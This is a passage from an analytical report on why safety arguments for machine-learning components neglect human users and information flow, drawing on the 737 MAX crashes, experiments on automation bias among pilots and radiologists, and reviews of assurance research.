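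Boeing tested pilots in a simulator that moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have, but it didn't simulate the false sensor reading that could cause this movement. On the real flights, the false reading also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and set off alerts that the instruments on the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. The airline crews therefore had to recognise several problems at once instead of the single problem tested in the simulator.

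The NTSB compared three flights on which a false reading activated MCAS.

| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the crash | Countered several nose-down commands, then switched off the electric trim that MCAS used | Landed |
| Lion Air 610 | Countered more than 20 commands in six minutes, the last few only partly | Crashed |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | Countered two commands, apparently switched off the electric trim, then apparently switched it on again | Crashed |

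NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training* reports that both Lion Air crews took about eight seconds to respond, which is how long a first correction with the trim switch could take. ThePrint reports three minutes and 40 seconds for the crew that landed, which is the time they needed to recognise the problem and stop MCAS.

Two crashes in three flights show that Boeing had no good reason to treat a correct response from pilots as nearly certain. Investigators examined these flights because of the crashes, so the ratio can't be used to estimate how often pilots would fail. The Indonesian investigators concluded that the assumptions about the crew were wrong and didn't fit the "major" classification, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

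The mistaken assumption about pilots also lowered the standard that MCAS itself had to meet. A more severe hazard classification would have required a more rigorous analysis, which could have exposed problems such as the design's reliance on a single sensor. The FAA doesn't allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe. Engineers could therefore have shown that MCAS met every requirement for a "major" hazard without showing that it was safe when pilots responded less well than assumed. An optimistic estimate of how well people will respond can lower the standard for a learned component in the same way.

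### Experiments with pilots

Accidents show that people can fail as a safeguard, but measuring how much a component changes their decisions requires comparing people with and without it. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger et al., 2024) reports such a comparison with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. Each pilot chose an alternative airport in three situations, using one of four versions of a planning tool. The basic version only showed information in a table. Another recommended up to three airports, and a third continuously highlighted possible problems during normal flight, such as a wet runway. The fourth combined these hints with recommendations in an emergency.

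In one situation, a power cut had closed Hamburg airport. The tool recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but many other aircraft were heading there and it was filling up. The tool didn't use traffic data, and the researchers had told the pilots that it used only the information in the table.

| Version of the tool | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Information only | 1 of 8 |
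| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 |
| Hints and recommendations | 3 of 8 |

With so few pilots, the effect of recommendations is very uncertain. The risk of this mistake was six times as high with them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.92 times, a slight reduction, to 39 times. The differences for the other two versions could easily be due to chance. In the group with recommendations, both pilots who thought of the traffic had started by setting the recommendations aside.

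The tool also helped pilots decide faster after a simulated engine failure. Those using any of the three assisted versions took 85 to 119 seconds less on average than those using the basic one, and nearly everyone chose a suitable airport. In the Hamburg case, air traffic control would probably have warned a real crew before they reached Hanover, so the mistake might have delayed the flight more than it endangered it.

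The tool Zhang and colleagues used ranked airports with a hand-tuned scoring formula, not a learned component. It ranked them correctly by its own criteria, so testing it against its specification would have found nothing wrong. When the pilots worked alone, they used their own knowledge of traffic, but most stopped using it when the tool offered an answer.

### Experiments with clinicians

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured how doctors respond to wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for findings in breast images. Beside each image they saw a suggested grade that they believed came from a new AI product, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

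| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures give both human quantities in the formula. The very experienced readers caught 45.5% of the wrong suggestions ($c$) and replaced 17.7% of the right ones with a wrong grade ($w$). If 30% of suggestions are wrong, as in the last 40 images, very experienced readers would get about 71% of grades correct and inexperienced readers about 62%. A reader who copied every suggestion would get 70%.

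People improve on the suggestions only if they correct more cases than they spoil, which means

$$e\,c > (1 - e)\,w$$

This holds for the very experienced readers when more than about 28% of the suggestions are wrong, and for the inexperienced readers when more than about half are. The calculation assumes that readers would behave the same way at any error rate, which is doubtful. A wrong grade is also not the same as a missed cancer, and clinicians who have worked with a real product for months may trust it more or less than these readers did.

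A wrong suggestion can escape a user's notice, and it can also make the user's own judgement worse. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice, so some of them must have given up correct answers. Because the component's output changes the supervisor's judgement, the component and its supervisor are not two independent checks.

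But correct advice helps a great deal. The same study found that it raised the chance of an accurate decision tenfold, though this probably refers to the odds, since a probability can rise tenfold only from 10% or less. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, AI helped doctors find air that had leaked around a lung, and emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases. That paper also cites a Taiwanese study in which the most junior readers gained most from AI. Inexperienced readers are also the most likely to follow wrong suggestions, so a hospital can't avoid that risk by reserving the tool for the staff who benefit most.

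Whether advice helps overall depends on how often it is right. Suppose, with invented figures, that doctors get 70% of cases right alone, 90% with correct advice and 40% with wrong advice. The advice helps on average if less than 40% of it is wrong. If 5% of it is wrong, the doctors get 87.5% of cases right. Evidence that a component is accurate is therefore good evidence that it will help these doctors, but it doesn't establish how many errors will remain. Someone who assumed that the doctors still checked each case as well as they did alone would expect them to catch 70% of the wrong advice, but they catch only 40%.

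### Doing without the supervisor

The mammogram figures support the argument for full automation. If 98% of the suggestions were right, copying them all would give 98% correct grades. Very experienced readers would reach only about 82% if they behaved as they did in the experiment, because they would keep replacing correct suggestions with wrong grades. The low crash rates of driverless taxis show that a machine can perform at least one demanding task without a driver's supervision.

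But a component without a supervisor has to meet the system's whole target alone. In the invented example at the start, people and the first component together let through one error in 10,000 cases. The improved component without a supervisor lets through five in 10,000, so removing people makes sense only when the component errs less than once in 10,000 cases. Between one error in 1,000 and one in 10,000, the component may err too rarely for people to supervise it well but still too often to work alone. A developer who wants to reach full automation by improving the component gradually has to pass through that range, and people outside the company may bear the risk.

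The 737 MAX also shows the danger of removing people too early. MCAS acted automatically, and the crew on the flight before the crash survived because they could switch it off. A version without an override would have been safer only if it also did not act on a single false sensor reading.

Full automation still leaves people whose behaviour affects safety. Saberi points out that when an automatic system makes a bad decision, the outcome can still depend on whether a worker nearby has the authority to override it. Mechanics and managers decide whether a machine is fit to run. NDTV reports that Indonesian investigators found Lion Air should have grounded the aircraft after faults on earlier flights. Driverless taxis have remote staff who answer queries from the cars, and they share the road with police officers and pedestrians. Full automation removes the supervisor's catch rate from the formula,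 but the safety argument still has to cover what these other people know and do.

### When evidence about the component carries over

Evidence that a component is safe applies most easily to the whole system when the component meets the system's target on its own and the machine limits how far users can override a correct output. If the train's network alone detects people reliably enough, and the brakes reapply three seconds after a driver cancels them, an inattentive driver makes little difference. The only remaining step is to show that three seconds without braking is harmless.

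If the target depends on people catching errors, the catch rate needs its own evidence, which is hard to collect when the component rarely makes errors. At one error per 1,000 cases, researchers would have to observe about 100,000 cases to see 100 errors. If people caught 90 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would run from about 83% to 94%, so people could be missing anywhere from 6% to 17% of errors.

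Researchers can save time by adding errors deliberately, as Dratsch and colleagues did. But people miss more failures when failures are rare, as the NTSB also noted after Tempe, so a catch rate measured with 30% wrong suggestions probably overstates how many errors people would catch from a component that errs once in 1,000 cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a simulation designed to measure, before clinical use, both the benefit of a voice-based diagnostic assistant and doctors' overreliance on it. The researchers deliberately made the cases difficult, so the study is more a stress test than an estimate for an ordinary working day. Their affiliations include the AI company Medsys AI.

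The conditions of the test matter as much as the number of errors. Boeing's simulator sessions involved pilots but left out the alerts that would accompany a real failure. A useful trial has to include the cause of the error, everything else that cause sets off, and participants who know no more about the component than its real users will.

Some claims that human checking makes a system safe can be rejected without a trial. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any driver to stop the car. In other cases, the user has nothing to check the output against. Htin gives the example of a tool that finds tumours from patterns too subtle for human vision. A clinician can't verify such a finding by looking at the same image, although a biopsy might confirm it or rule it out.

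Better design can raise the catch rate. Htin suggests making people commit to a view before they see the machine's output, for example by having a judge write down reasons before seeing a risk score. Some pilots in the airport experiment proposed this for recommendations too. Htin also wants systems to indicate when a case lies outside their training data, and operators to practise on failures as well as normal operation. Explanations of the output seem less dependable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that they don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

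A measured catch rate also applies only to the version of the component on which it was measured. After an update, the remaining errors may be rarer and harder to see, and users may have heard that the new version is better. The developers can rerun their accuracy tests overnight, but they would have to observe users again to find out whether the catch rate is still 90% or has fallen to 75%.

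## Why information flow and users have received less attention

The discipline of human factors studies how people work with automated machines, so the complaint that safety research neglects users is false if it means that nobody studies this. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), from the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, traces the discipline back seven decades. Cockpit designers already have to meet requirements based on it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, by Strong, Rogers and colleagues, found 140 empirical studies of people working with AI in medicine alone, published between January 2015 and October 2025.

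The other possible meaning is that few safety arguments for learned components use this knowledge. That is probably true, but the evidence is thin.

### What the reviews show

The nearest thing to a count comes from Silva Neto, Camargo and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Assurance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Systems*. They found 329 peer-reviewed papers that deal directly with the subject and identified five main approaches:

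- testing the component as a black box
- enclosing it in a safety envelope
- designing AI that fails safely
- analysing its internals together with explanations of its outputs
- following an assurance process throughout the system's life

None of these focuses on users, although explanations are partly for them and an assurance process can include them. Nobody seems to have published a count of assurance papers that contain a user model, so the claim of neglect rests mostly on researchers' judgement. For example, *Verifiably Safe and Trusted Human-AI Systems* (2023), a research agenda, describes approaches that combine social science with computer science as "less considered".

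Reviewers who focus on users also report a gap. In *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries*, Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues (2023) began with 640 articles and kept the 24 in which intended users worked with an actual AI system in a safety-critical industry. They treat this share, 3.75%, as a sign of how little research there is. I don't find that convincing, because broad database searches return many irrelevant articles. Strong and colleagues kept only 0.8% of their 17,463 records and still had 140 studies.

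The 24 articles themselves are better evidence. Bach and colleagues rated the maturity of each AI system and found that none had been proven in operation. Four were complete and qualified, and 16 had not gone beyond a laboratory test or a proof of concept. The studies had between 4 and 129 users, averaging about 27.

Sixteen of the 24 studies used only subjective measures, such as questionnaires about trust, which can mislead. In one study, users said that a physical control interface demanded more mental effort than a digital one, but their heart rates showed no extra load. A safety argument also needs evidence of how often people catch a wrong output, which trust scores don't measure.

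The most direct evidence about safety arguments comes from *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (2025), in which Preston, Sujan and Habli reviewed 22 projects from a University of York programme on assuring autonomous systems. The projects ranged from fruit-picking robots to satellites that detect wildfires. The reviewers judged that only one had applied a method for understanding the wider work system, meaning the people, tasks, tools and organisation around the AI. Some other projects had looked at safety from a human-centred perspective, for example with STPA, Leveson's method of hazard analysis, but these were "in the minority".

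The count of exceptions depends on a strict definition. One project, SafeSCAD, trained a neural network to predict how quickly a driver would take over from an automated car. Its team called the framework human-centred, but Preston and colleagues disagree because the project did not start from the wider work system. By the definition in this report, SafeSCAD did model users. The team on another project, about managing medication, described it as focusing on the clinical system and not on the technology. A more generous reader would therefore count more than one exception. The 22 projects also all come from one programme, so they can't represent the whole field.

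### A network stays the same and a person does not

One explanation for the neglect is that a trained network is easier to analyse than the people who use it. The network is a fixed mathematical object, so anyone who has the file can calculate its output for any input and, apart from small rounding differences, get the same answer next year. Drivers, by contrast, learn, get tired and behave differently when they know someone is watching. Bach and colleagues warn that modelled users may differ from real ones, and that interactions with the same system can vary between people and places. They cite a robot that helps people with Parkinson's disease sort their medication. Tests with students went mostly well, but patients found that the robot's procedure didn't match how they sorted their pills, and its speech, shape and size bothered them.

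This explanation is partly right, but engineers also model other things that vary, such as wind and road users. In a benchmark for closed-loop verifiers, the simulated pilot can choose among several accelerations. The models in Wang and Pinto's survey come from aviation, so researchers have long considered pilots' behavior regular enough to model. The SafeSCAD team used formal analysis to measure the uncertainty in its network's predictions about drivers.

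The explanation works even less well for information flow. The system's design determines whether a lamp in the cab changes when fog makes the camera network unreliable, so an engineer can check this without predicting anybody's behaviour. A search for mode confusion like Rushby's needs only a simple model of how the user thinks the system works, and it could be part of the safety case for any learned component with a display. It can't reveal the network's own errors, but that is hardly a reason to leave it out.

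### What researchers can measure and compare

Research on components has shared benchmarks. Anyone who builds a neural network verifier can enter VNN-COMP and get a score that other researchers understand. Research on users has no equivalent. Bach and colleagues found no agreed term for the interaction they were reviewing, and seven of their 24 articles used no term for it. Strong and colleagues report that studies define effective collaboration inconsistently. If one team measures trust and another measures time saved, comparing their results doesn't show which design is safer.

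Benchmarks can also lead researchers to leave people out of studies about people. CARE, for example, used reference labels in place of a human reviewer, probably because the labels were already available.

Research on chatbots and other generative AI shows the same preference. According to *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024), most safety evaluations test single responses to prompts that researchers chose. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that when people do take part, they usually rate the outputs. Google, for example, asked experts to judge its models' answers to 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. This measures how good the answers are, but not what someone could do with them.

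Medical devices suggest that component results can also be enough for approval. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports on a study of all 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by 5 December 2025. Only 2.5% of them had links to registered prospective trials, which researchers announce in advance and run on new patients. The medical information service epocrates adds that 82% of the 34 trials used diagnostic accuracy or a similar technical result as their endpoint, and that manufacturers ran 94% of them. So a manufacturer can usually get clearance without a registered trial of what happens in the clinic, although other studies, such as tests in which doctors read stored images, may have measured how the devices change decisions.

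Benchmarks may be a result of the emphasis on components and not its cause. Katz, Barrett and colleagues published their verifier and its ACAS Xu properties in 2017, three years before the first VNN-COMP, so people were already interested in the problem. But a benchmark makes the next paper easier to write and publish, which probably widens the gap.

### The cost of data about users

Suppose 27 users, about the average in Bach and colleagues' review, each see one wrong output and all of them catch it. By the zero-failure formula, at 95% confidence, similar users could still miss such an error up to about one time in ten. Researchers could show each person more errors, but repeated responses from one person are not independent, and people become suspicious. By comparison, the test of a checker for railway signs used 45,472 images.

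Results from one site, such as a catch rate from one radiology department, may also not apply at another. Hospitals differ in their patients, staffing and computer systems, and Bach and colleagues expect most AI systems to need significant adjustment at a new site.

The law can also make users harder to study. Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming*, collected 103 statements from 20 people who work on AI assistants for cockpits, control towers and airports. Eight statements concerned legal matters, including which data about operators a system may record and for how long. Another eight concerned how to measure the collaboration between people and AI. The statements came from a 25-minute workshop session in which the group that listed the most challenges won a badge, so the counts reflect what came to mind more than what is most important. The legal question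 still matters, because measuring how operators respond requires recording them.

Cost only partly explains why users have received less attention, since developers also pay a great deal for labelled images. In some systems the data on users already exist. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but seldom watched the recordings. Cars, trains and hospital software could log every time a user overrides an output, and developers could analyse those logs without paying for experiments.

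### Separate professions

Another explanation is that different people do the two kinds of work. Software assurance grew out of computer science and reliability engineering, while human factors grew out of psychology and ergonomics. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* gives some support to this view, noting that most existing human factors assurance methods were not designed for AI. An engineer may therefore find no ready-made method for the train driver's part of a safety case.

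But some people work on both sides. Ibrahim Habli helped write AMLAS, and he was also one of the three people who reviewed the York projects and found them too narrow. He and two colleagues from those fields, Mark Sujan and John McDermid, co-wrote *Design Principles for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Hughes, Jia and colleagues, 2026). Rushby worked on mode confusion long before he wrote about guarding learned components.

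York's experience suggests that such contact isn't enough. Preston and colleagues describe a project that applied AMLAS to an AI system that advises doctors about sepsis. They think several stages could have included a study of the work around the system. The specialists were available, but the method didn't require their contribution. The division between the professions is probably a cause of the neglect, especially where no one is required to bridge it.

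### Removing the operator, or relying on the operator

Developers who expect to remove the operator soon have little reason to spend years modelling one. Some taxis already run without a driver, and Silva Neto and colleagues cite a 2020 roadmap in which EASA aimed to certify the first safety-critical AI systems by 2025 and fully autonomous ones by 2035.

This explanation doesn't fit the systems that people are building in most other fields. In 16 of Bach and colleagues' 24 articles, the AI gives advice and a person makes the decision. The European Union funds research on AI assistants that work alongside pilots and controllers, so at least one large funder doesn't treat the operator as temporary. No source here documents a funder rejecting research on users because it expected to do without them.

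The opposite explanation is that developers rely on the operator to take responsibility. Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues note that human operators currently carry the responsibility for safe operations in aviation. Bach and colleagues write that people in medicine still disagree about who is liable when a clinician follows bad advice from an AI. After the death in Tempe, prosecutors charged the operator.

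A developer may not intend to shift the blame, because rules such as the FAA's allow a safety argument to assume that users respond correctly to a clear warning. A manufacturer that tests this assumption gains nothing toward approval if pilots respond well, but if they respond badly, the hazard classification becomes stricter and the design more expensive.

Manufacturers also want to avoid accidents and lawsuits, which gives them a good reason to test their assumptions about users. There is little direct evidence of developers' motives. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that organisations can keep human oversight in name while losing the capacity to examine what the machine recommends. They present this as a perspective and don't estimate how often it happens. The evidence that rules permit untested assumptions about users is much stronger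 than the evidence that developers want someone to blame.

### The case for working on the component first

Researchers have good reasons to concentrate on the component. A network that misses people on the track is dangerous however well the driver's display works, so somebody has to find and reduce its errors. Improving the component can also make it less important to know how many errors users catch. Suppose that the network errs in 10 of 10,000 cases, the target for the system is at most 2, and drivers are known only to catch between 30% and 90% of the errors. Between 1 and 7 errors then get through, so nobody can say whether the system meets its target. Reducing the network's errors to 2 would meet the target without any study of drivers, provided that drivers can't override correct outputs. Showing that drivers catch at least 80% of the original errors would also establish that the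 system meets its target, but only for those drivers and that version of the network.

A poor user model can also do harm, as when MCAS had to meet a lower standard because of Boeing's assumptions about pilots. An engineer who doubts every model of how users' trust changes over months might reasonably prefer a safety argument that doesn't rely on users.

This defence is strongest when engineers give users no credit, but they usually give users credit without examining it. The SMIRK team, for example, relied on the driver to brake but collected no evidence about drivers. Assuming that the driver is always watching is also a user model, and it is weaker than most of the models that people who make this defence warn against.

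Preston and colleagues also reply that developers can't finish the component first and add the people later, because the component's requirements depend on the work around it. They want evidence that the interactions among people, technology and organisation leave the overall performance acceptably safe. Their best example is the only project they credit with studying the wider work system. The project concerned an AI platform, already piloted in Copenhagen, that the Welsh Ambulance Service was considering. The project team used observation and interviews to study six elements of the work: people, tasks, tools and technology, the organisation, the physical environment and the external environment. It then drew on the results to recommend how the service should use the AI.

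A study like this doesn't need a computable model of the user, so the objection about weak models doesn't apply. However, it gives no error rate to compare with a target. For instance, it can show that a dispatcher has no time to read an alert, but not how often a dispatcher will miss one.

I find the reply convincing about requirements, and AMLAS's own advice on cancer screening supports it. The evidence that human-centred methods make systems safer is weaker. Preston and colleagues say that some hazards of the fruit-picking robots "could have been missed", but don't identify one. They were still planning the assurance framework they recommend, and intended to base its first requirements on their review and a further study of the literature.

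### Signs of change in 2025 and 2026

The clearest change is in European aviation. EASA's recent proposals treat human factors together with AI assurance. The Eurocontrol paper, part of an EU-funded project called HAIKU, lists 165 detailed requirements in eight areas, from design to the readiness of the organisation. Its design teams applied them to three prototypes:

- an assistant that directs a single pilot to the right instruments after a sudden shock, which can disrupt thinking for about 20 seconds
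- an assistant that helps a crew choose another airport
- an assistant that carries out repetitive tasks for a tower controller, who can veto its actions

The teams found the requirements acceptable and usable at different stages of design. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the requirements prevent errors. According to the paper, the last radical change in how pilots and machines share work came when computer displays arrived in cockpits, and it at first led to a series of accidents involving automation. The paper is meant to help avoid learning about AI through accidents as well.

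Safety engineers have also begun to treat assumptions about users as something to keep checking. In *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, Post, Woods and IJtsma (2025) propose reassessing throughout a system's life how people use it, because wrong assumptions about this often lead to breakdowns. They wrote the paper for the 2026 meeting of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, whose symposium published Preston and colleagues' review a year earlier.

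Some funders support work on users. The EU pays for HAIKU and for JARVIS, the project behind the workshop on AI assistants, and a British research council funded Preston and colleagues' work. But ARIA has shifted its new funding towards verified software, where users matter less. Nobody seems to have added up how much funders spend on components and on users.

The evidence best supports two explanations for the limited attention to information flow and users: researchers produce results that they can compare, and developers produce the evidence that an approval requires. The cost of user data makes both problems worse. Pilots are probably no easier to model than doctors, and experiments with either are expensive. Yet human factors requirements for AI are appearing first in European aviation, where the regulator asks about the crew, while hundreds of medical devices have reached the American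 market without a registered trial. Aviation also has an older tradition of studying its operators, so regulation can't be the only cause. The difficulty of modelling people explains why the available models are weak, but not why safety arguments so often omit even a simple check of what the user can see.

The EU AI Act's duty of human oversight starts to apply in December 2027, which may help show why providers haven't measured how often people catch a wrong output. If they start measuring it then, the reason was probably that nothing required them to.
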